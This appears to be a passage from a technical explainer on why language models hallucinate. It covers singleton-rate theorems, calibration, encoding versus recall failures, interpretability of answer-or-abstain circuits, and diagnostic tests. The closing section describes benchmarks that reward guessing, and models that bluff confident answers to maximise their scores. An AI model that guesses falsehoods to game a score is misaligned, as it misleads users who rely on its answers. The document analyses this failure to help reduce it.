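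Each of those dates then has a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000, so the model marks the true birthdays of all 200 people as false. These birthdays are a fifth of the true items, which are half the test, so the misclassification rate is 10%. Doubling it gives 20%. Since *δ* is zero here, subtracting |*V*|/|*E*|, which is 0.3%, leaves a minimum error rate of 19.7%. The actual error rate is 19.9%, because the model writes about the 200 people a fifth of the time and picks the right date once in 365 tries.

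The result holds for any architecture, whether or not the model writes one word at a time. Theorem 2 generalizes it to models that respond to questions.

### Two meanings of calibration

In the example, *δ* was zero because the model wrote about the 200 unfamiliar people exactly as often as real texts do. *δ* measures calibration, which is how closely the probabilities a model assigns match how often the corresponding things are true or occur. For example, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. Here, *δ* compares the model's probability for a statement with how often that statement appears in real text.

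A model can depart from calibration in more than one way, with very different results.

| What the model does about the 200 people | *δ* | Minimum from Theorem 1 | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its probability over all 365 dates | 0 | 19.7% | 19.9% |
| Settles on one date for each person | 20% | None | 19.9% |
| Never mentions them | 20% | None | 0% |

The model in the bottom row writes only about the 800 people whose birthdays it has learned, so it imitates real text less closely but is more truthful. Replacing the 200 invented dates with "I don't know" would also work, and would also raise *δ* if that phrase is rare in real texts. But the middle row shows that poor calibration is not enough to prevent errors. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved a general version of this point. In their analysis, giving any probability to statements outside the training data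 forces errors. If a model spreads that probability widely, most of it goes to false statements, and if it concentrates the probability on one statement, that statement is almost certainly false. Their proof assumes that the model cannot tell which unseen statements are more likely to be true, which is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic.

Pretraining pushes *δ* towards zero because it penalises the model for assigning low probability to the training text. Kalai and colleagues show that whenever *δ* is not zero, the model could reduce this penalty by scaling the probabilities of all statements above the threshold up or down together. Any model flexible enough to make that adjustment will tend to make it. It will then write about unfamiliar people at the natural rate. Because it has not learned their birthdays, most of the dates it gives will be wrong.

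In the causal pies, the missing date is one slice and calibration is another. Calibration is desirable in prediction, but it can contribute to errors when a model generates text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, uses the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna" because people often type it. A model that writes such sentences by itself, with the same probabilities, will make false claims about what people ate.

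Calibration can also refer to the confidence that a model states. If an assistant says it is 70% sure of each of a hundred answers, about 70 of them should be right. This kind of calibration helps users decide which answers to check, and it doesn't conflict with Theorem 1. An assistant that abstains when unsure can have well-calibrated stated confidence and a large *δ* at the same time.

A model can state its confidence accurately and still hallucinate often. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and reports 0% confidence has no calibration error, while one that is always right and reports 0% confidence has the largest possible calibration error. They were discussing Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions whose makers treat calibration error as a rough sign of hallucination.

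Evidence about a model's calibration on multiple-choice questions may not apply to its free writing. OpenAI's published charts for GPT-4, a 2023 model, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. This fits the theory, but Kalai and Vempala note that the charts don't cover the model's free writing.

### What facts that appear once reveal about facts that never appear

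A developer can estimate how often a fact will be missing from the training data, but can't list the missing facts. Alan Turing devised the method, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, and 20 are of species recorded only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a species the birdwatcher hasn't recorded is then about 20%.

This is because 20 of the 100 sightings are of species that appear only once in the notebook. Each of those sightings would have been of a new species if it had come last, so the next bird should be a new species about 20% of the time.

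Kalai and Vempala applied this to language models. They assumed that training documents contain only truths, with at most one fact each, that plausible falsehoods greatly outnumber truths, and that the model cannot infer unseen facts from seen ones. Under these assumptions, the hallucination rate is at least the singleton rate (the share of training examples that state a fact appearing exactly once), minus the model's miscalibration and some small terms. Their model wrote freely and could not abstain. Theorem 3 in the *Nature* paper adds questions and abstentions, for facts whose answers are random and unrelated to one another:

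error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 / |*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*) / √*N* − *δ*

|*E*| is now the number of wrong answers available for each question, and *N* is the number of training examples. The inequality holds with a probability of at least 99%.

In Kalai and colleagues' example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The guaranteed minimum is lower than 20% because the bound subtracts other terms. With 364 wrong dates, 2/|*E*| is 0.5 percentage points, and with 100 million examples the next term is 1.5 points, so a perfectly calibrated model has a guaranteed minimum error rate of 18%. With only a million examples, that minimum drops below 8%, though the likely error rate is still near 20%.

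Kalai and colleagues prove the inequality by treating the birthdays missing from the training data as if they were drawn at random after training. This works because nothing in the training data depends on those dates, so no learning method can anticipate them. The proof includes a calibrated model that does about as well as possible. It memorises every date it has seen and, for people it has not seen, guesses at random as often as real texts would give a date. In the birthday example, its error rate is at most 20.1%, so the minimum can't be much higher.

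This model answers correctly about every person who appears once in the training data and makes errors only about people who never appear. So the theorem does not show that models get singletons wrong, although real models often may. The number of singletons indicates how much is missing, just as rare birds suggest that other species have not yet been seen. Deleting the singletons from a dataset would lower that number without supplying any of the missing facts.

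The singleton rate is also measured over training examples rather than people. If a training set has five examples about Einstein, three about Marie Curie and one about each of two obscure clerks, half of the people appear only once, but the singleton rate is 20%. The error rate is weighted the same way, so half of the questions are about Einstein. On a benchmark that asks only about obscure people, the share of wrong answers could be much higher than the theorem's minimum.

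Collecting more text does not necessarily solve the problem of rare facts. Developers remove duplicate documents, which leaves more facts mentioned only once. Kalai and Vempala also note that in many natural distributions, a roughly constant share of items appears exactly once, however large the sample grows. For example, new obituaries and town meeting minutes add facts that nobody repeats.

### An experiment that changes both causes

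If missing facts and calibration are separate causes, changing either one should change the error rate. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found that it does, using small models and data whose composition they controlled.

The researchers set the singleton rate by repeating some facts more than others. They drew the number of copies of each fact from a Pareto distribution, in which a few items are very common and most are rare. Changing the distribution's shape produced datasets ranging from heavy repetition to almost none. To change calibration, they gave extra weight to a small, random share of the training examples. This made the model overconfident about those examples, and it wrote about unfamiliar things less often.

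The first experiments used bigram models, which choose each word by looking only at the one before it. Each training example was a film record with six parts: actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, although nobody had deliberately changed it, so the two causes would have been hard to separate using observational data. In a separate intervention that kept the singleton rate fixed, giving extra weight to about 6% of the examples halved the hallucination rate in some cases.

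They then fine-tuned four transformer language models, two versions of Google's T5 and two of OpenAI's GPT-2, on invented biographies. Lower singleton rates again went with fewer hallucinations. In T5-small, at a singleton rate of 27.65%, using 5% of the examples ten times each near the end of training cut hallucinations by roughly 40%. In the GPT-2 models, repeating examples near the end increased hallucinations, while repeating them at the start reduced hallucinations by 8–10%. Repeating examples at both points did not help any of the models.

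So both factors mattered, but the effect of calibration depended on the model and the timing. The bigram results also suggest that the two causes interact. Extra weight reduced errors most when the singleton rate was high, because there were few errors to prevent when few facts were missing.

Miao and Kearns's experiment does not fully separate the two causes, because they calculated the singleton rate before repeating any examples. For T5-small, using 500 of the 10,000 examples ten times each brings the total to 14,500, and counting those repeats lowers the rate from 27.65% to about 18%. The repetition could therefore be considered a change in the data. That change cannot fully explain the result, though, because the same repetition early in training left the T5 models' final hallucination rate unchanged.

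The intervention behind the 40% reduction had drawbacks. Miao and Kearns separately tested whether the models could complete prompts such as a person's name followed by "birthday is". After the intervention, accuracy on these prompts stayed about the same, while the untreated model kept slowly improving. A model might also bring up the repeated facts where they do not belong. The four transformers are very small by current standards, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a leading model would do.

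Rare examples may also be useful. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained two larger models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b, to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. They tested the models on formulas that entered a public database after the training data ended. A singleton here was a combination of chemical elements that appeared only once in the training set. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, both models correctly proposed more of the new materials. In a further test, gpt-oss-20b also made more wrong proposals as the rate rose.

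Because chemistry has patterns, a guess about an unseen material can be better than chance, while a guess about an unseen birthday cannot. A developer who filters out rare examples to reduce hallucination might therefore do little harm to a directory of people but considerable harm to a research tool. Uzunoglu and colleagues found a similar drawback to repeating the data. When they went through the second-stage training set three or five times instead of once, additional singletons no longer led to additional discoveries.

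### Errors that singletons do not explain

Theorem 3 covers pretrained models, which almost nobody uses directly. Post-training can change which questions a model answers, and the bound does not apply to a model that abstains on every unfamiliar question. In the 2025 preprint, researchers from OpenAI describe a system that would never hallucinate. It has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and it replies "I don't know" to anything they can't answer. The researchers conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for pretrained models, and even then the proof requires good calibration. Adding abstentions to the training text would not be enough, because a calibrated model abstains only as often as abstentions appear in that text. Assistants still guess after post-training for separate reasons, which involve how developers grade them.

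The bound also applies only to arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. A model can learn the rules of spelling or arithmetic from examples and apply them to new cases, so a missing example does not explain its failure at such a task.

Kalai and colleagues attribute some of these failures to a poor model, meaning one that cannot represent the task well or has not learned to. Their example is the question of how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, and other assistants gave answers as high as 7. As with SPELL, the difficulty is that the word is split into tokens, here D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, the data does not explain DeepSeek-V3's errors.

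Theorem 1 also applies when even the best version of a certain type of model misclassifies many statements in the "Is this valid?" test. It implies that every model of that type will make many errors. For example, a trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two. It therefore makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after "He lost it and was completely out of", although the first should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". If the two sentences are equally common, the model will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. Fixing this requires a longer context.

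Invented references are the most important counterexample to the singleton explanation, as both theory papers acknowledge. Authors publicize their work, so a publication usually appears in many places, such as a CV, a journal's website and other papers' reference lists. The singleton rate for publications should therefore be low, and Theorem 3 then gives no reason to expect many errors. Yet language models are notorious for inventing references. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites studies in which the share of made-up references ranged from 18% to 95%, depending on the model and how researchers asked.

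Rarity still matters for references, but a paper can be mentioned many times and still be too rare for a model to recall accurately. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) tested GPT-4.1 on computer science papers and found that accuracy rose strongly with the number of citations. The model reproduced details almost word for word only for papers with more than about 1,000 citations. A paper with 200 citations is well below that level, even though it is far from a singleton. The required output format did not let the model abstain, which probably increased the errors.

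The number of times a fact is mentioned only partly explains whether a model recalls it. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), the correlation between citations and accuracy was 0.60 for titles and 0.50 for first authors, but only 0.04 for years. A reference normally prints the year near the title, so both should appear about equally often in the training data. Something other than frequency must explain why repetition helps models recall titles but not years.

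Limited memory is one possible cause. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store every reference, since its parameters (the numbers it adjusts during training) must also hold everything else it learns. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) offers some support from very small transformers trained to recognize which random strings were on a list. A model with about one parameter per item gave some strings that were not on the list the same high confidence as strings that were. If capacity is the problem, a searchable database could help even if it contained only the original training text.

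To check whether missing or rare facts explain the errors on a topic, a developer with access to the training data can group questions by how often the text states the answer, for example never, once, ten times and a thousand times, and measure the error rate in each group with the same prompt. If errors are common only where the answer never appears, the data lacks those facts, and adding them or providing search should help. If errors remain common even for answers stated a hundred times, the model either did not store the answer or stored it but cannot produce it when asked, and the error rate alone doesn't show which.

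## Check for facts the model has stored but fails to recall

When a model gets wrong a fact that appears a hundred times in its training text, the cause may be an encoding failure, where the model never stored the fact, or a recall failure, where it stored the fact but doesn't produce it when asked. An encoding failure calls for more text on the subject or a larger model, while a recall failure calls for a change in how the model uses what it has stored, such as different post-training or more computation before it answers.

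In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called WikiProfile to measure how often models fail to store a fact and how often they fail to recall one they have stored. They concluded that the best models have stored nearly all the facts they were asked about, and that recall is the main problem. This is partly right, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how the paper defines the two failures.

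### The WikiProfile test

WikiProfile has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. The questions are of three types:

- Two encoding tests supply the start of the Wikipedia article, usually about 100 words, and stop just before Paterson's name. The model has to complete the sentence in one test and answer a question about the bassist in the other. The passage resembles the text in which the model probably met the fact during pretraining.
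- Four recall questions leave the passage out. Two direct questions ask for the bassist, in different wordings. Two reverse questions name Paterson and ask for the band.
- Four multiple-choice questions repeat the recall questions with a list of possible answers.

The researchers asked each of 13 models every question eight times with thinking and eight times without. Thinking here means the model writes intermediate text before its answer. A language model graded the roughly 4.5 million replies.

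A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable replies are correct. Abstentions and partly correct replies don't count either way. A fact is encoded if the model, without thinking, passes at least one of the two encoding tests. A fact is known if the model passes all four recall questions. The table gives the share of facts in each category for five of the models.

| Model | Not encoded | Encoded, not known even with thinking | Encoded, known only with thinking | Encoded, known without thinking |
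|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8% | 17.6% | 17.9% | 56.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

The rows add up to slightly less than 100% because the models knew up to 1% of the facts with thinking but did not pass an encoding test for them.

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, GPT-5 still failed to recall about a third of them and Gemini 3 Pro about a quarter. Of the facts that GPT-5.2 did not know even with thinking, 72% were recall failures. Results from Google's Gemma models suggest that larger models have fewer encoding failures but more recall failures. From the 1-billion-parameter model to the 27-billion-parameter one, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23%, while recall failures rose from 13%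 to 32%, because the larger model had stored many more facts that it could fail to recall.

Rare facts follow the same pattern. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Among encoded facts, it recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking, a gap of 21 points. A lack of storage therefore explains only a small part of this model's errors on these rare facts, although researchers had usually explained such errors that way.

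### How much the definitions matter

Passing at least one of two questions is much easier than passing all four of another set. A model that passes each of the six questions 90% of the time, independently, would count as having encoded 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²) but as knowing only 66% of them (0.9⁴), even though all six questions are equally hard for it. GPT-5's actual figures without thinking are 95% and 62%.

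In real results, a model that fails one question about a fact is more likely to fail the next. This narrows the gap, so the definitions explain much of it but not all. The published breakdown allows a rough correction. With thinking, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for about 95% of the facts it had encoded. About 5% of all facts were therefore encoded but not recalled on both direct questions, and another 4% were not encoded, so recall failures are a little over half of its failures. Under the rule that requires the model to pass all four questions, they are three quarters.

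Users do ask reverse questions, which is a reason to include them. But "over 70% of errors" is a share of facts rather than of wrong answers, because a fact counts as a failure even when the model passes three of the four questions about it.

The encoding tests might also be too easy to pass, since 100 words of context can help a model guess. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable answers, and Gemma 3 1B passed an encoding test for only 14% of the facts, so most answers are not obvious from the passage. But larger models guess better, so some of the facts they appear to have stored may be good guesses. Even when the researchers raised the pass mark from 50% to 99%, the best models still encoded nearly all the facts.

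The choice of Wikipedia matters more, because other websites copy and paraphrase its articles and developers are likely to favour it as training text. Even the "rare" facts come from public pages. The researchers also dropped questions for which a web search gave several answers or no clear answer, which probably removed some poorly documented facts. A model can therefore store 98% of the facts in WikiProfile and still have no record of an obscure person's birthday, the kind of fact that the singleton bound covers. GPT-5 answered only 39% of the more specialised AA-Omniscience questions correctly, and WikiProfile doesn't show how many of the other answers GPT-5 had stored.

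### Reverse questions

The reversal curse, as in the example of the footballer's mother, appears in WikiProfile as a gap in recall between direct and reverse questions. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. Every other model except Gemini 2.5 Flash also recalled more when asked directly.

The gap disappeared in the multiple-choice versions. Nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the connection in both directions and only fail to recall it in one.

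That inference goes further than the evidence, because a model with a one-way connection could also pass the multiple-choice test. Once "Love and Money" is among the options, the model can start from the band and check whether its bassist was Paterson, which is the direction it learned. The multiple-choice result still shows that the fact is somewhere in the model, which rules out missing data as the cause. It also supports the earlier doubt about adding more copies of a fact in the same direction.

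### Why thinking helps with simple facts

Thinking can help a model recall facts as well as calculate. In models that developers had trained to think, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known. It recovered at most about 20% of the facts that were not encoded, which suggests that the models were mostly retrieving answers rather than working them out. Their answers also became more consistent, so the gain did not come simply from trying a wider range of answers.

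Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. It raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap between them from 9 points to 2. Merely telling a model to think step by step was less effective. It made the Gemma models more likely to answer correctly at least once across repeated attempts, but they gave the correct answer less consistently.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied why thinking helps recall in Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model whose thinking can be turned on and off. In one experiment, they replaced the model's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. On a corrected set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% with this filler. Writing the sentence only once helped less. Each extra token gives the model another round of computation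 before it answers, and this computation seems to help by itself. But filler longer than about 2,000 tokens made the results worse.

The content of the thinking helped as well. The model named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal when thinking was off, but with thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then removed the answer from the list and gave the rest to the model with thinking off. It answered correctly again, but it answered wrongly when given filler of similar length instead. Recalling the first nine kings had apparently made the tenth easier to retrieve.

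The model may also invent the facts it uses as reminders, which can lead to errors. Gekhman and colleagues checked each fact in a separate query to the same model with web search. On the SimpleQA questions, 41.4% of the replies whose intermediate facts were all true ended in a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of the replies with at least one false fact. Part of the difference arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared replies to the same question.

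Developers can probably improve recall further. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models do not make the best use of their thinking for recall unless prompted, and that reinforcement learning can train them to use it better.

### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

WikiProfile treats a fact as stored if the model can produce it after a long passage. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) used a stricter test that needs no passage. They asked three small models each trivia question six times and kept the questions that a model answered correctly every time. Then they changed the text around those questions and asked them again.

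The models now got 3–14% of these questions wrong. Some of the changes were meant to distract them, such as a story about a weak student, with spelling mistakes. But the models also made errors when told to be accurate. Llama 3.1 8B had consistently named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" after being told to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

To check that these errors differed from errors of ignorance, the researchers used steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it answers. They calculated the average difference between the activity behind correct and incorrect answers, then shifted the activity towards the correct side. Steering adds no facts, so it should mainly help where the model already has the answer. It corrected 13–21% of the errors on questions the models had shown they could answer, and fewer than 8% of the errors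 on questions they had always failed. The difference is clear, but most errors of both kinds remained.

Calderon and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant effect of rewording in 104 statistical tests. The two findings are compatible. Calderon's team compared total scores, which can stay the same while a model loses some answers and gains others. Simhi and colleagues followed individual answers that started out right, so they could only observe losses.

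They also measured the models' certainty and found that it was high for between 9% and 43% of the errors on facts the models had stored. A stricter answering policy would miss those errors because of the high certainty, and more data would not prevent them because the model already stores the fact.

### The circuit that decides whether to answer

A model needs some internal signal of whether it can answer a question, and researchers have found part of one. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is active by default and makes the model reply that it lacks the information. When a question mentions a familiar name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, other features suppress this circuit and the model answers. The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin left the circuit active, and Claude declined to name his sport. When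 the researchers activated the features for a known answer, Claude claimed that Batkin played chess.

The signal can fail without interference, because recognising a name is different from knowing a particular fact about the person. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to weaken the model's default refusal, even though the model did not recall a correct title.

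Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found similar signals in other models, for players, films, songs and cities. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, one signal became active for the real film *12 Angry Men* and another for the invented *20 Angry Men*. Strengthening the signal for unknown names made the model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar subjects, and could make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. This signal also weakened the parts of the network that look up a subject's attributes, so if it became active for a name the model knows, it could interfere with recall as well as with the decision to answer.

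The effects were weaker in larger models, and Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts. The experiments show that changing the signal can change whether a model invents an answer, but not how many everyday hallucinations begin this way. One prediction is that, at the same level of missing knowledge, models should invent more answers about people whose names they recognise than about complete strangers. A tester could check this without looking inside the model.

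### Frequent associations that outweigh true ones

A model can also have the right fact stored but give a wrong one because the wrong one occurs more often in similar text. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt about a successful singer who was born in New York, never watched *The Lion King* and has a first name starting with "El". The answer should be Elvis Crespo. The model answered Elton John, who wrote songs for that film and was not born in New York.

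Their explanation is that certain combinations of words in a prompt, which need not be next to each other, each push the model towards certain outputs. They define the strength of a push as

Ψ = log [ P(output given the combination) / P(output) ]

Ψ is zero if the combination makes no difference and positive if it makes the output more likely. Under simplifying assumptions, these effects add up, and a hallucination occurs when the total for the false answer exceeds the total for the true one. In the final version of the study, Sun and colleagues attribute such hallucinations to false associations that are more frequent than the correct ones. They also attribute the reversal curse to associations that run only from earlier words to later ones.

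To find the combination behind a given error, the researchers randomly replaced words in the prompt many times and recorded which surviving words made the error likely. They then kept only those words, which made up half the length of the original prompt, and filled the gaps with other text. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters repeated the same false output 46.5% of the time on average, compared with 19.8% for words chosen by the best competing method. In another case, GPT-4o was asked to summarise a paper given only its web address. It described a different and much more famous paper from the same year, and still did so when nearly everything except part of the address was nonsense.

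These experiments are good evidence that the words in a prompt can trigger a particular falsehood, but the evidence that the associations come from training is weaker. For Olmo-7B, whose training text is public, the researchers compared how reliably a combination of words triggered a false output with how often the combination and the output appeared in the same document. The correlation was high, at 0.72, but they did not retrain the model with fewer such documents, so some other property of common phrases might contribute.

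### Knowing the facts and choosing wrongly

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested directly whether models err when they have the facts they need. They wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fit two similar scientists, then added a detail to each description that ruled one of them out. For example, a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" could be Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein. The model had to pick the right scientist without a search tool. The researchers also asked it separately about the decisive detail for each scientist.

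The table gives results for four models at their lowest thinking setting. "Both facts" means the model answered both separate questions correctly.

| Model | Wrong choices, all questions | Wrong choices, both facts | Wrong choices, not both facts | Share of wrong choices made with both facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2.5% | 2.0% | 19.0% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 7.9% | 34.5% | 58% |
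| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 19.0% | 39.7% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 34.5% | 41.3% | 55% |

More than half of each model's wrong choices came on questions where it had both facts. Missing knowledge still matters, as the middle columns show. Gemini was about nine times as likely to choose wrongly when it lacked at least one of the facts. Most of its errors came on questions where it had both facts only because those made up 97% of the questions.

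DeepSeek, on the other hand, mainly had trouble applying the facts, and having them made little difference. More thinking cut its error rate from 37.2% to 10.6% and Claude's from 23.9% to 6.2%, but barely helped GPT-5.2 and slightly hurt Gemini. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight combinations of model and thinking setting made no errors.

A second set of 500 questions tested everyday choices, with the decisive information given in the prompt. A typical puzzle of this kind is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. Error rates on the 500 questions ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. Some of these errors are more bad advice than false statements, so they only partly concern hallucination.

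Hu and colleagues attribute both sets of errors to frequency. They argue that a common association, such as short distances with walking, overrides the detail that should decide the answer. They support this with a theorem, but it assumes that the prompt does not change which of the two options the model finds more plausible, so it is no surprise that the more frequent option wins. The data also contradict the simplest version of the explanation. Models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, and GPT-5.2's error rate at high thinking fell from 13.5% to 8.2% in those cases. The researchers suggest that specific associations matter, such as a person with a prize, rather than general fame. They could not count those associations because the models' training data is private. Their experiment supports the claim that models can fail to apply facts they have, but it does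 not establish why.

### Telling the failures apart without access to the weights

None of the behavioural tests above requires access to a model's weights, its internal numbers. A practitioner can therefore use them on a commercial model, with questions from the subject that matters. Suppose a museum's assistant names the wrong sculptor for a statue, and a local history page that was online before the model's training ended gives the right name. The practitioner turns off search and tries the following, repeating each test about eight times:

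1. Ask the question plainly, with thinking off and then with thinking on.
2. Supply the history page up to the word before the sculptor's name, with thinking off, and ask the model to continue. The passage must not mention the name anywhere.
3. Offer the correct name among three plausible wrong ones.
4. If the original question combined several facts, ask about each one separately.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
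|---|---|
| Wrong when asked plainly, right after the passage | Recall failure |
| Wrong without thinking, right with it | Recall failure that thinking can fix, or a successful inference |
| Wrong when asked openly, consistently right in multiple choice | Recall failure, unless the wrong options were easy to rule out |
| Right on each separate fact, wrong on the combined question | The model has the facts and does not apply them |
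| Right when asked plainly, wrong in the original conversation | Something in the surrounding text triggers the error |
| Wrong in every test | Probably an encoding failure |

To make the comparison fairer than the one in WikiProfile, the plain question and the passage test should ask for the same answer and require the same number of correct replies. Otherwise the harder test will make recall look worse than it is.

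It is also worth controlling for guessing by running the passage test on statues unveiled after the model's training ended, whose sculptors it cannot have stored. If the model names 10% of them correctly, a similar share of its successes on older statues may be guesses. Ferrando and colleagues used the same idea when they checked their signals on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

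One statue is too few to justify a change of strategy, so the tests need a sample of the assistant's errors, perhaps a few hundred. Cost is seldom an obstacle. Calderon and colleagues put the cost of testing a leading model on all 2,150 facts at about $500, and less without the multiple-choice questions. But results for one model don't transfer to another. When Simhi and colleagues compared pairs of models on questions that both could answer, the models' errors overlapped little.

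Practitioners diagnose an encoding failure by ruling out the alternatives, but a model that fails every test may still have stored the fact in a form that none of the prompts brought out. Gekhman and colleagues found that the share of questions with at least one correct answer kept growing as they sampled more answers, up to 100 per question, so eight failures don't prove that the fact is absent. The diagnosis is most reliable when the practitioner knows that the model never had access to the fact, for example because it appears only in an unpublished museum catalogue.

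## Check whether post-training and grading teach the model to guess

A model that never stored a fact, or cannot recall it, can still answer "I don't know". Whether it does so depends largely on what it learned in post-training. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers unintentionally train models to guess, because the tests they use to compare models reward guessing.

The argument combines three claims: a model's answering policy affects how many falsehoods it states, training rewards shape that policy, and public benchmarks shape those rewards. The evidence differs a great deal from claim to claim, and a developer could accept one without accepting the next.

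### Why guessing beats abstaining

Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is then never the best choice, however unsure the model is:

1. One of the finitely many plausible answers is correct, so at least one of them has a probability *p* above zero of being correct.
2. Giving that answer earns *p* points on average, and abstaining earns none.

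On a test with 1,000 unknown birthdays, a model that guesses at random earns about three points and states about 997 falsehoods. A model that abstains states no falsehoods but ranks lower. OpenAI researchers compared such guessing to students bluffing on exams in the 2025 preprint, and wrote that language models are always in "test-taking" mode.

The proof describes the best strategy for a test, but it doesn't show that any model follows that strategy. Whether a model does depends on how developers train it.

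Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks, most from popular leaderboards, to find out how common such grading is. Nine give essentially no credit for abstaining. These include GPQA, a multiple-choice science exam with no "I don't know" option, and SWE-bench, where a model repairs real software and a wrong repair scores the same as an admission of uncertainty.

The exception is WildBench, which gives some credit for "I don't know". A language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations. An "I don't know" could therefore still score below a partly invented answer.

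The review dates from mid-2025, and one of the leaderboards has since stopped updating. Scoring has also changed a little, as Raschka reported, and the general index from Artificial Analysis now gives some weight to avoiding hallucination.

### Penalties and open rubrics

Many exams for people deduct points for wrong answers. Suppose a wrong answer costs *L* points and abstaining scores zero. A model with a probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) points on average by answering. That is more than zero only if *p* is above a threshold *t*:

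*t* = *L* / (1 + *L*)

With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. At 80%, it gains 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points on average by answering. At 60%, it would lose 0.6 points on average, so it should abstain. The threshold is 50% with a penalty of 1, which Artificial Analysis uses for its net score, and 90% with a penalty of 9. Ordinary accuracy has no penalty for wrong answers, so its threshold is zero.

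No single penalty suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than a false statement about how much weight an elevator can carry. They propose open rubrics, in which each test question states the score for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. For example, abstaining might earn 75% of the credit for a right answer, which sets the same confidence threshold for answering as a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer. A model can then guess in a quiz and abstain where mistakes do serious harm, and the test measures whether it adjusts to the stated scores.

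The drawback, which they acknowledge, is that people seldom state a threshold when using an assistant. A model could learn to be careful when a prompt mentions penalties and keep guessing otherwise.

### A check that lowers accuracy and prevents errors

Kalai and colleagues tested which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a remedy for hallucination. The remedy was a consistency check, in which a model answers the same question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the user gets the first answer; otherwise, the model abstains.

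They tried the check with four models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The arrows below show how the results changed when they added the check. The middle column comes from subtracting each model's score with a penalty of 1 from its accuracy, so rounding may put it off by a point.

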